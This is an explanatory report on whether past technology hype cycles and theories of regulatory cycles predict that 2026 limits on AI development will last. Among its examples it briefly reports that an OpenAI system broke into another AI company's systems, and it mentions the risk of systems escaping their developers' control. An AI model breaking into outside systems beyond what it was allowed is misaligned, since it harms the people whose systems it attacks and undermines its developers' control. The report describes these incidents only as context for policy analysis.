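# Do past technology hype cycles show whether limits on AI development will last?

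## What a hype cycle is and what would count as lasting constraint

In early December 2026, people who followed artificial intelligence (AI) disagreed about whether the emerging limits on its development would last. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had postponed training its next model from November to January, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Democrats had won both houses of the US Congress, and The National Law Review, in *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, expected bills on the safety of the most capable models to gain momentum from January 2027. Investment was still climbing. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion on AI infrastructure between July and September, up from $113 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Some observers expected the limits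 to fade, as alarm about earlier technologies had. Others expected them to harden, as limits on nuclear power did. A third group thought a financial bust would slow AI regardless of the rules.

These expectations all rely on what happened to earlier technologies. The hype cycle, a popular summary of that history, is the claim that expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse, and then recover to a realistic level.

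### Gartner's five phases

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, popularised the phrase "hype cycle" in a January 1995 report, "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". The entry for *hype cycle* in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, traces the idea to Howard Fosdick, who had already coined "hype curve". Fenn was writing for companies deciding when to buy. She advised them to look early at technologies that might have a large effect and to wait before adopting those that promised only small improvements. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) described the cycle's phases in detail.

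A hype cycle starts with a technology trigger, such as a breakthrough, public demonstration or press release, which draws attention to something that exists only as research and laboratory prototypes. Press coverage then climbs towards the peak of inflated expectations. The first products are expensive and hard to use. Linden and Fenn give the example of the Bluetooth headset, which cost $200 in 2002, although they expected its chip to eventually cost about $5. Start-ups multiply, while most large companies study the technology but do not act.

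Then users push the first products to their limits, the faults become public, and the technology slides into the trough of disillusionment. Journalists lose interest, and suppliers merge or fail. At this stage, fewer than 5 percent of potential users have adopted the technology. But the surviving suppliers improve their products, a wider range of users learns what the technology is good for, and expectations rise again along the slope of enlightenment. Mainstream use takes off on the plateau of productivity, typically once about 30 percent of the intended users have adopted the technology.

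Linden and Fenn estimate that a normal technology takes five to eight years to go through the hype cycle. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging take two to four years and skip the peak and the trough, while "long-fuse" technologies may need one or two decades. Linden and Fenn put AI among the long-fuse cases, citing a science-fiction-style fascination far ahead of its capabilities. They also called it a "phoenix", their word for a technology that repeatedly passes through enthusiasm and disillusionment.

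### What the curve measures

Linden and Fenn labelled the vertical axis of their curve "visibility", which Gartner later changed to "expectations". Mark Raskino, a Gartner analyst, explained the choice in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* by saying that visibility is only a symptom. He said the most accurate name would be "future expected value", meaning people's belief in what the innovation will one day be worth. The axis has no unit. Gartner's analysts agree on where each technology belongs, judging mostly by the amount of hype in the early phases and giving more weight to maturity, performance and adoption later on. Each technology also has its own scale, so the heights of different peaks cannot be compared.

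Linden and Fenn drew separate curves for adoption and technical progress beside the hype curve. They placed the peak of hype at a time when hardly anyone uses the technology and the products perform badly. In Gartner's current description, product usage is already increasing at the peak, though there is still more hype than proof. The newer wording fits generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) far better, since millions of people already use it, but it also makes it harder to say what would rule out a peak.

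The five phases of the hype cycle do not show when legislatures act or whether they later repeal what they passed. Linden and Fenn mention regulation only in passing in their 2003 report. They list it among the issues that slow technologies such as biometrics, but also note that digital signatures require it.

Gartner's statements about AI in 2026 show that the curve has little to do with spending. In January, Gartner (2026) announced that AI would be in the trough of disillusionment throughout the year, and in the same release forecast that worldwide spending on AI would grow by 44 percent, to $2.52 trillion. By September the forecast had risen to $2.7 trillion, with generative AI still in the trough, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*. Yet on 28 September Gartner's Japanese branch placed frontier AI, meaning the most capable models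 in existence, at the peak of inflated expectations, as reported in ITmedia's *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう“幻滅期” 2026年、「過度な期待」のピークにある5項目とは？*. These placements need not contradict one another. Linden and Fenn allowed a technology to hold different positions in different uses, and gave the example of speech recognition, which was further along in call centres than on desktop computers. A forecast about frontier models that is based on AI being in the trough therefore probably relies on the wrong curve.

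### Enthusiasm and alarm

Gartner's curve tracks enthusiasm, the belief that a technology will be very valuable. The dispute about limits largely concerns alarm, the belief that the technology will do serious harm. People often treat enthusiasm and alarm as the same excitement, which is bound to fade.

In Linden and Fenn's account, bad press begins when products do less than their sellers promised, whereas the alarm of 2026 grew out of systems that did more than their developers intended. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists OpenAI's announcement on 21 July that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, followed by similar disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and Google over the next two months. Disappointing products would give people less reason for this kind of fear, while impressive ones can raise both hope and fear.

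Evidence that hype fades does not by itself show that alarm will fade. If progress stalled, frightening incidents might plausibly become rarer and legislators might turn to other things, but this would have to be shown. Alarm about AI also combines different concerns. In one exit poll from the November elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the figure covers both subjects together, it does not distinguish fear of the models from anger about electricity bills. A slump in data center construction would ease the anger but might not reduce the fear.

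Alarm can also reduce enthusiasm. On 20 November the S&P 500 share index fell 3.7 percent, to more than 10 percent below its October high. The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* listed doubts about AI spending and the election of candidates who wanted to slow data-center construction among the reasons. Ten days later Anthropic announced its training delay, and its shares rose 15.9 percent that day. One day's price change is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, but it counts against any simple rule that caution and confidence move in opposite directions.

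### Three sources of constraint

In this report, a constraint is anything that stops developers from training or releasing AI systems they otherwise would, or delays them in doing so. Constraints come from law, companies' own decisions, and shortages of money, electricity or chips. The source matters because different people can end each kind of constraint.

Laws are slow to undo because removing one takes a legislature, a court, or a government that declines to enforce it. The legislative process also makes them slow to pass. The National Law Review notes that President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029 and that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. It also describes the new Congress as much less likely to vote for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Without preemption, state AI laws would stay in place. Some proposals for federal law are much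 stricter than others. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulators to be able to block a model's training as well as its sale.

Voluntary commitments are limits that a company sets for itself and can drop without breaking any law. Besides the training delay, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that in turn build their own. Such promises seem to come under strain because a company that waits alone can give up much of its lead. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.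 A law that made every company wait would remove part of that disadvantage, and Amodei is asking for regulation, though he rejects an outright pause.

Shortages can limit AI development even when no one intends to limit it. Business Standard reports that even the four big technology companies can no longer pay for their AI spending out of their own cash; Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, which also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. Spending on that scale depends on lenders and shareholders, who can pull back because of interest rates or poor returns, without considering safety. Physical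 capacity can also run short. Google already has more demand for its data centers than it can meet.

The sources of constraint overlap. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, by Crowell & Moring's count. Those measures are law, but if they slow AI, it will be by making computing capacity scarce.

### When a constraint counts as lasting

This reference counts a constraint as lasting if it still binds after five years and after a change of government or company leadership, though other thresholds would be defensible. Five years is longer than a US presidential term and is the low end of the five to eight years that Linden and Fenn give for a normal technology to move through the hype cycle. A limit that meets this test has therefore lasted through at least a short swing in opinion. The test is lenient for a long-fuse technology, which takes longer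 to move through the cycle.

Both conditions are necessary. A rule that has lasted five years under the government that wrote it may not survive a government that opposes it, and a company policy that has outlasted one chief executive by a month may not last much longer. A limit also binds only if developers would go further without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so one has to infer it from what developers do when the limit is lifted, or from what unregulated rivals do in the meantime.

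Anthropic's delay itself is too short to count as a lasting constraint unless the company extends it for years. The safety standard behind it might count if every later model had to meet that standard before training and some of them had to wait. A limit can also be useful without lasting. Amodei wants a slowdown for what he calls "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", and a limit that achieved its purpose over two years and then ended would count here as temporary.

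No limit adopted in 2026 can meet the definition before 2031. Until then, evidence about whether it will last has to come from older technologies, older AI rules and early signs.

### What an argument from hype cycles has to show

Anyone who uses the hype cycle to predict whether limits on AI development will last relies on three claims: AI is in such a cycle, similar things usually follow these cycles, and what follows includes (or excludes) limits on development.

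The hype cycle can fit nearly any technology's history. In Linden and Fenn's account, a technology can skip the peak, return to it repeatedly, linger in the trough as a "ghost" that works but that few people want, or go extinct before it reaches the plateau. Saying that AI is on a hype cycle therefore predicts nothing unless we specify beforehand which path it is on and which measure, such as press coverage or investment, would show a departure from that path.

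The usual view is that expectations recover after the disappointment. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, summarise the stages as the peak, disappointment and recovery of expectations. Whether most technologies do recover has to be settled by counting cases. Linden and Fenn are inconsistent on this, calling the pattern "inevitable" but also writing that "most" technologies conform to it.

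The hardest inference to support is the one from a technology's recovery to the fate of limits on it. Gartner's phases end in mass adoption, which can coexist with strict control. Medicines are in everyday use, yet in the United States a new drug needs approval before sale. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants an agency for AI with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Under such an agency, AI could reach mass adoption while each new frontier model still needed approval. Predicting that limits will fade therefore requires cases in which governments dropped controls as a technology became familiar, while predicting that they will harden requires cases in which the controls stayed. Either prediction also requires defending a choice of reference class, the set of past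 cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case, and explaining why AI belongs in it.

Even a sound argument of this form would not cover every case. If lenders stopped financing data centers, training would slow with no rule in force, and an observer who looked only at the pace of new models might credit regulation. A rule can also last without slowing anything. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. A law requiring the same reports could last for decades without ever delaying a training run, in which case it would not count as a constraint under the definition above.

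A funding bust and a rule can also come at the same time, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Developers who cannot afford a large training run will comply with a ban on large training runs, so it won't be clear whether the ban is constraining them until funding returns.

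## What theories of technology cycles predict about constraint

The phases of Gartner's hype cycle don't include legislation, so predicting whether limits on AI will fade or harden requires a theory that accounts for politics. Several writers have offered such theories, mostly about other subjects, such as pollution or bank failures. Most agree that public alarm eventually subsides, but they disagree about what remains of the rules afterwards.

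### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem remains unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. In the first, a few experts worry about a problem but the public does not. In the second, dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, alarm the public, and people become confident that the government can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people realize that a solution would take money and that much of it would involve millions of people giving up things they enjoy. Cars cause a great deal of smog, for example, but Americans keep buying them for the mobility. In the fourth, interest declines as some people lose heart, some avoid thinking about a threatening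 subject and some get bored. Usually another problem is also starting to alarm the public by then. In the last stage, the unsolved problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals of interest.

The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), which reprints much of the article, likens the pattern to Gartner's hype cycle. The shapes are similar, but interest falls in Gartner's account because the product disappoints and in Downs's because the remedy is expensive. A thriving AI industry would therefore not stop the decline in interest that Downs describes, and might speed it up, since more people would have something to lose from limits.

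Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the alarm of 2026 will subside as voters notice what they give up by limiting it. But Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are dull, or have become so. AI fits this description only in part. Its benefits are widespread and its investors are powerful. Whether it hurts only a minority depends on the type of harm, because job losses hit some occupations much harder than others, while a system that escaped its developers' control could threaten almost anyone. On dullness, Downs noted that interest in the causes of the riots dropped sharply once television stopped showing them. A year or two without an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face would be a fair test of whether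 alarm about AI fades in the same way.

Downs's theory doesn't support the idea that rules fade when public attention does. According to Downs, the agencies and programmes that governments create at the height of attention "almost always persist", and often still have some effect. He gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for the War on Poverty, which was still operating in 1972 although poverty had left the centre of public debate. The example is weaker now, because Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, though Head Start, a preschool programme that the office had launched, outlived both.

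*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, by the political scientists Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood (1985), tested Downs's theory. Peters and Hogwood pointed out that Downs never made clear whether the government acts before or after the public realises the cost. If it acts before, it has already created an agency with a budget, and the agency's staff and clients will defend it when interest drops. Peters and Hogwood used the US Government Manual to collect 2,071 changes in federal organisation between March 1933 and July 1982, which they sorted into new bodies, replacements and abolitions. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, including defence, welfare and transportation, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards than before. In environmental policy, Downs's own subject, the count rose from 11 changes in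 the 1960s to 22 between 1970 and mid-1982.

This is decent evidence that governments stay involved in a subject but weak evidence that they stay strict, because the data count a reorganisation that guts an agency the same as one that strengthens it. The pattern has exceptions. Housing peaked in the 1940s, yet Peters and Hogwood counted 16 changes there in 1933–39 and only 13 to 20 in each decade after the peak. Public works went from 16 changes in the 1930s to none in the 1970s, which could mean neglect or a settled routine.

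### Panics about new media

Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) describes a cycle in which alarm moves from one technology to the next. People become worried about a new technology, typically one that takes up children's time. Politicians gain publicity by sharing the worry and leave scientists to find answers. The scientists have no theory to carry over from the previous technology, so they start again, asking first whether the new one harms children in general and only later which children it harms and which content is harmful. Before they have results that policymakers can use, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

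Radio is one of the cases Orben examined. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. Many parents today would be happy for their children to listen to a radio play instead of using their phones. Research did not settle the public's concern in any of Orben's cases.

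Orben's theory predicts many speeches and research grants but few effective rules that arrive in time. She regrets this because she thinks some intervention is needed to ensure that technologies benefit society. She also reports an exception, in which the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment in 1954 and his work was instrumental in getting restrictive legislation on comics passed. So a panic based on poor evidence can still produce law. The theory is also harder to apply to AI, because the newer technology that draws attention away from today's models may well be another AI model, and people would then have no reason to shift their alarm away from AI.

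The Center for Data Innovation, an advocacy body, has used a similar idea to argue against regulation. In its 2023 paper *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro urged policymakers to delay any rules aimed directly at generative AI until what they called the hysteria had passed. Their "tech panic cycle" begins when few people know the technology and fears are low. Campaigners then raise the alarm, partly because alarm attracts funding, and threatened industries, journalists and politicians amplify it. Fears peak, then fall as the public uses the technology and finds it harmless or useful, and finally the campaigners move on to something else. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the rising phase, before the peak.

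Their evidence comes from printed books, recorded sound and film. Their strongest case is probably the 1942 strike in which the American Federation of Musicians banned its members from making records, because it saw recording as a threat to live musicians' jobs. The ban halted production, but it collapsed because the public wanted records. A poll found that 73 percent of Americans wanted legal action against the union, and after a Senate hearing the union agreed to wind down the ban in exchange for royalties.

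In other cases from the same history, restrictions lasted. The British Board of Film Censors started in 1913 with two rules and had seven by 1926. During a scare over violent home videos in the 1980s, Parliament made it illegal to supply a video that the board's successor had not approved. Grady and Castro report that the censorship laws have since become looser, not that they were repealed. They also list Hollywood's Production Code among the restrictions that worried politicians imposed, but the code was the film industry's own, in effect a voluntary commitment, and the studios kept it for more than thirty years. All these rules governed what films could show, not whether people could make them, and the industry grew under them.

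The mechanism also fits recent events poorly. If familiarity reduces fear, fear of generative AI should have been falling for some time, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Yet the alarm of 2026 came after more than three years of mass use. A defender could reply that the peak is taking longer to arrive. In Grady and Castro's account, worry about cheap books ran from the early nineteenth century into the early twentieth. But a cycle that can last a century is of little use to a legislator trying to predict the next five years.

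The choice of cases is another problem. Critics of novels, jazz and cinema feared that the content would corrupt other people, usually the young or the poor. Some fears about AI are of this type, and Grady and Castro reasonably compare a report linking a man's suicide to a chatbot with nineteenth-century stories about the victims of novels. But the argument over training frontier models concerns harm to people who were not using the product, as in the break-ins of 2026. A history made up mainly of fears that proved wrong also cannot show what share of fears prove wrong. That would require including technologies such as asbestos and leaded petrol, where the people who raised the alarm were right.

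The motives for alarm differ too. Grady and Castro attribute alarm largely to what campaigners and newspapers gain from it, but by late 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic was also alarmed, and his company was delaying its own product. Self-interest may still play a part. Grady and Castro note that Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and created a rival AI laboratory within a month.

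### Public pressure as a source of law

Darrell West's *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (Brookings, May 2025) predicted the opposite outcome from a similar starting point. At the time, Congress was considering a ten-year block on state AI rules, and President Trump had repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI. West argued that this freedom would not last. In what he calls a common reform cycle, advocates promote a new technology's benefits, problems accumulate, the public demands intervention, and policymakers respond with oversight based on documented evidence. He cited a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of American adults had concerns about AI, and noted that Republicans and Democrats shared these doubts.

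The part of this forecast about the public has held up well. By December 2026, documented incidents had accumulated and voters had made AI an election issue, but the new federal oversight was still only a prospect. West also describes no downswing, so his "cycle" runs only from complaint to law, and he leaves open whether the law survives once the complaints stop.

West cites cars, television and the internet as historical examples but doesn't identify the laws that followed. Television is an awkward choice because Orben draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. In her account, a US task force concluded that violence on television contributed to violent behaviour, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. West sees problems piling up until the government responds, while Orben sees politicians and the public using the evidence selectively.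 Both patterns begin with public outcry. Whether the outcry of 2026 is more like the one over cars or the one over comic books depends mostly on whether the alleged harms are real, which a theory of cycles cannot establish.

### Crashes and the rules that follow

Two theories suggest that a financial bust could change the law as well as the flow of money.

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, from mechanised cotton spinning to information technology, each lasting about half a century. Each begins with an installation period, when financiers invest heavily in a new industry and its infrastructure. Institutions built for the previous technology don't suit the new one, and speculation outruns real returns until the market crashes, as it did with railways and the dot-coms. The recession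 and public anger that follow make it possible to rebuild institutions, including controls on finance. If that succeeds, a deployment period begins in which the technology spreads through the whole economy and more people share in the gains.

On this view, the rules that last come after the crash. The limits of 2026, adopted while investment was still climbing, would be provisional. The institutions Perez has in mind also help a technology spread. After the crash of 1929, they included bank regulation and the welfare state, which gave more people the means to buy what mass production could supply. Her sequence therefore supports a forecast of more regulation better than one of slower development. It is also unclear where AI belongs in the sequence. The crash is still to come if AI starts a sixth revolution, but it happened in 2000 if AI belongs to the information revolution, which Perez dates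 from 1971.

The law professor John Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, is more pessimistic about what happens to rules after a crisis. His "regulatory sine curve" rests on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small, well-organised groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. Banks can pay for permanent lobbying, while depositors and investors mostly do not organise at all. A crisis briefly reverses this because, as Coffee (2012) explains in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, it gives ambitious politicians a reason to take on the work of organising the public, and they pass a reform. When public anger fades, the industry regains its advantage. Regulators implement the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and finally the legislature cuts the law back.

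Coffee traces the pattern to 1720, when the South Sea Company's shares collapsed and Parliament banned joint-stock companies that lacked a royal charter. The cycles vary widely in length. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which kept commercial banks out of underwriting securities, remained largely unchanged for about half a century. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a response to the 2008 financial crisis, went a few years at most before it was weakened. By Coffee's account, nearly all American movement on financial rules from 2012 onwards was towards deregulation. Congress raised the size at which a bank faces the closest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, and regulators drafted limits on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. Still, Coffee thought it would be an overstatement to say the act had been erased, and he accepted that some trimming corrects mistakes made in haste, such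 as the original $50 billion threshold, which was probably too low.

Coffee's explanation for the difference helps in judging AI rules. In the 1930s the public may have understood what Glass-Steagall was for, and the reforms targeted people whom the crash had turned into villains. Dodd-Frank was aimed at systemic risk, the danger that one large bank's failure brings down others, which few voters understand. Few people care about the exact size at which a bank needs closer supervision. The industry could also promise easier credit if the rules were loosened. Many proposed AI rules resemble the Dodd-Frank kind. A threshold of computing power above which a developer needs approval is abstract and easy to raise quietly, and the industry can promise cheaper and better products in return. If Coffee is right, such thresholds would erode first, while rules tied to an event that people remember, such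 as a requirement to stop AI agents from attacking outside computers, would last longer.

Coffee describes Europe as an exception because it moved more slowly after 2008 but had not undone its reforms ten years later. He tentatively suggests that this is because a single party can dominate the US Congress, first to pass reforms and later to dismantle them, whereas no party or leader controls the European Union. By that logic, a Democratic Congress facing a Republican president in 2027 would struggle to pass strong AI laws, but any that passed would be fairly safe from repeal until one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. A president could still weaken enforcement without Congress, and Coffee counts weaker enforcement as part of the retreat.

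The theory's weak point is its assumption that the public loses once it stops paying attention. Ziegler and Woolley (2016), in *After Dodd-Frank*, found that small advocacy groups opposed the financial industry with significantly more success than existing theories would predict. AI also has advocacy groups, and they can keep working on a rule without the whole public's attention.

Perez's and Coffee's accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Glass-Steagall's quiet half century covers the years when Perez says mass production spread through the economy. The Federal Reserve loosened the act in the 1980s, when investors were financing the installation of information technology. Coffee attributes the loosening to lobbying, while Perez would attribute it to a new technological revolution outgrowing old institutions. The earliest case, the ban of 1720, fits Perez's account somewhat better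 because, according to Coffee, it lasted until the railways needed to raise huge amounts of capital. Under both accounts, a rule limiting AI development could easily meet this report's five-year test and still disappear later.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, made timing the central problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects, so any control looks arbitrary. By the time the harm is apparent, he writes in a passage Orben quotes, control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow". Other technologies and institutions have adjusted to the new one, so changing it means changing them as well. Orben's example is a British attempt to make pornography sites check their users' ages. With the internet already part of daily life, the checks would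 require databases of highly sensitive personal information.

Collingridge's dilemma has no downswing, and it makes the other theories' predictions more discouraging for anyone who wants effective limits. West and Coffee expect laws to follow visible harm, which is when Collingridge expects control to be most expensive. That expense also matters in Downs's third stage, when the public learns how much a remedy would cost and starts to lose interest. If adoption keeps raising the cost, a government that waits for proof may find that the public supports action in principle but is unwilling to pay for it.

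AI in 2026 is on both sides of the dilemma. Millions of people and many businesses already depend on existing models, so withdrawing them would be disruptive. A model that hasn't been trained has no users, so Anthropic could postpone its next training run for weeks without breaking anyone's software. Limits on future training should therefore be less disruptive than limits on systems in use. This advantage shrinks as companies borrow to build data centers, because their lenders then depend on the next model too.

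The same process can protect a rule. Once companies have hired compliance staff and designed their products around an approval process, abolishing it becomes harder too. Peters and Hogwood make a similar point about the employees and clients of public agencies. A rule adopted early would have more time to become entrenched in this way, but it might target the wrong harm. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they prove mistaken. A short, renewable halt to training fits that advice better than a permanent licensing law, but a limit that is easy to reverse is also less likely to last.

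Collingridge did not claim that late control is impossible, and he gave no measure of how difficult it becomes, so a single successful late law would not prove him wrong. Most of the other theories are similarly imprecise. The conditions for refutation in the table below are inferred from each theory's mechanism.

| Theory | What cycles | What it predicts for law | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
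| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | Public attention to a problem | Agencies and programmes created near the peak mostly survive the loss of interest | Alarm about AI stays high for years after voters have felt the cost of limits, or the new agencies close as soon as it fades |
| Sisyphean cycle (Orben) | Worry, which moves from one technology to the next | Publicity and research grants, with effective rules arriving too late | Research settles the main concerns about AI in time to guide effective rules |
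| Tech panic cycle (Grady and Castro) | Fear, which falls as people use the technology | Pressure for rules dissolves, and rules written at the peak come to look misguided | Fear keeps growing among regular users, or the predicted harms occur on a large scale |
| Reform cycle (West, Brookings) | Nothing returns to its starting point; problems and public pressure build up | New oversight follows documented harm | Documented harm and public demand continue for years without new law |
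| Installation, crash and deployment (Perez) | Investment, and the institutions around it | Lasting rules come after a crash and help the technology spread | Lasting AI rules take hold without a crash, or a crash leads to no new institutions |
| Regulatory sine curve (Coffee) | The balance of power between the public and the industry | Strict rules after a crisis, then weak enforcement and erosion | Enforcement stays strict long after public interest has faded, despite industry lobbying |
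| Control dilemma (Collingridge) | Nothing; knowledge of harm grows while control gets harder | Early rules look arbitrary, and late ones are slow and costly | Governments repeatedly restrict widely used AI systems quickly and at low cost |

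## How often technologies follow the hype cycle

Researchers have tried only a few times to count how many technologies follow the hype cycle, mostly using Gartner's own charts. If nearly all technologies recovered from disappointment, a slump in AI would probably be temporary, and so would any slowdown in development that came with it. The counts so far suggest that recovery is less common than Gartner's curve implies.

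### Tests against news, searches and patents

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They chose three for a closer test: tidal power, photovoltaic panels, and power plants that turn coal into gas before burning it. For each one, they counted news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure interest, then compared the results with Gartner's method. They strongly criticised that method and urged Gartner to use a mathematical model to determine each technology's position.

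In 2016 Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. Their paper is not a fully independent check on Steinert and Leifer's earlier one, because Steinert worked on both and both relied on Gartner's material. Dedehayir and Steinert suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of technology life cycles, without necessarily keeping Gartner's model. Steinert and Leifer tested three energy technologies, which is enough to cast doubt on Gartner's method but far too few to show how often technologies in general complete the cycle.

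Hype patterns also vary a lot between fields, according to Van Lente, Spitters and Peine's *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013). They compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than older superconductors need. They concluded that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact, such as hopes for one project and hopes for the whole field. They deliberately chose technologies that had been through a hype, so their comparison can't show how common hype is.

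Other researchers did find signs of the cycle. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, report that Alkemade and Suurs analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three fuels they followed. In Shi and Herniman's view, academic research has done little beyond verifying that hype cycles exist. But Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, thought the literature had had little success even at that. They probably disagree because they count different things as a hype cycle. A burst of attention followed by a drop is easier to find than the full sequence ending in mass adoption. Shi and Herniman also point out that the hype cycle's vertical axis can stand for either expectations or visibility,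 so two researchers can measure different things and both report a hype cycle.

Campani and Vaglio's own model produces a trough without anyone being disappointed. They assume that the total number of scientific papers in a new field grows along a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

C(t) = k / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

In this equation, k is the eventual total, r is the growth rate, and t₀ is the moment of fastest growth. The number of papers per year is the slope of the curve, so it rises to a peak and then falls. Patents draw on all the knowledge accumulated by then, so the number of patents per year follows the same S-shape as C, after a delay t*. Adding papers and patents together gives a peak, sometimes a dip, and then a plateau.

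Campani and Vaglio scaled the peak in papers to 1 and the plateau in patents to 0.5. With those heights, their equations give a dip only if the delay is longer than about 2.1/r, or roughly four years in a field where r is 0.5 per year. They tested the model on organic light-emitting diodes, the basis of many phone screens, where research took off in 1990 and patenting in 1995. Papers peaked and patents levelled off, much as the model predicted, but the fitted delay was too short to produce a dip. The model stops at patents, so it doesn't test adoption, but it is still a reason to distrust a trough that appears only when someone combines two different measures. Gartner's analysts do something close to this when they judge young technologies mainly by hype and older ones mainly by maturity.

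### Counting the technologies on Gartner's charts

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, found no useful review of Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies, so he wrote his own, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which became so common that people stopped noticing it, and "emergent computing", which people forgot. It also showed speech recognition as nearly mature, though it was still decades from maturity.

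Mullany came to believe that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle, according to a passage quoted by David Gerard, a blogger critical of blockchain. Mullany thought people believe in the cycle because they unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were and recall successful technologies more easily than failed ones.

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) extended Mullany's work by combining Gartner's placements with the magazine's own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies move from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough do not recover. British railways and the internet fit the cycle well. Cloud computing, solar power and social media spread without a comparable crash. Home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes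 lost their early appeal and had not regained it. The estimates are hard to check because the article gives neither the number of technologies nor the rule for deciding when one has recovered.

Together the two estimates imply that half of all technologies enter the trough. If six in ten of those stay there and four in ten leave, the 20% of all technologies that recover are four-tenths of the share that enter, which must therefore be 50%. Another 30% of all technologies would stay in the trough, and the remaining half would never enter it.

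This calculation assumes that both estimates describe the same set of technologies and that every technology that leaves the trough reaches widespread adoption. The Economist states neither assumption. If only three-quarters of those that leave the trough reach widespread adoption, two-thirds of all technologies must enter the trough. The result also depends on how one reads "maybe a fifth". The table varies that figure and keeps the 40% recovery rate and both assumptions.

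| Share completing the whole cycle | Enter the trough | Stay in the trough | Never enter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 37.5% | 22.5% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The technologies that never enter the trough include successes such as cloud computing, but probably also some that vanished early and some that were still near their peak when The Economist counted. The figures therefore don't show what share of technologies succeed.

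One study appears to contradict The Economist's completion rate of a fifth. *Picking the ICT technology winners*, by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, analysed 151 technologies from Gartner's charts for 2008 to 2017. According to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), it showed that most of these technologies go through all five stages before gaining wide acceptance. But ten years of charts is not much longer than the five to eight years that Linden and Fenn allowed for a normal technology, so many of the 151 must have been partway through the cycle when the period began or ended. Perhaps most technologies move in the expected direction while Gartner lists them, but far fewer stay listed until the plateau. Both findings could then be true, but only The Economist's would help much in estimating a technology's chance of recovery.

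### Weaknesses of the charts as evidence

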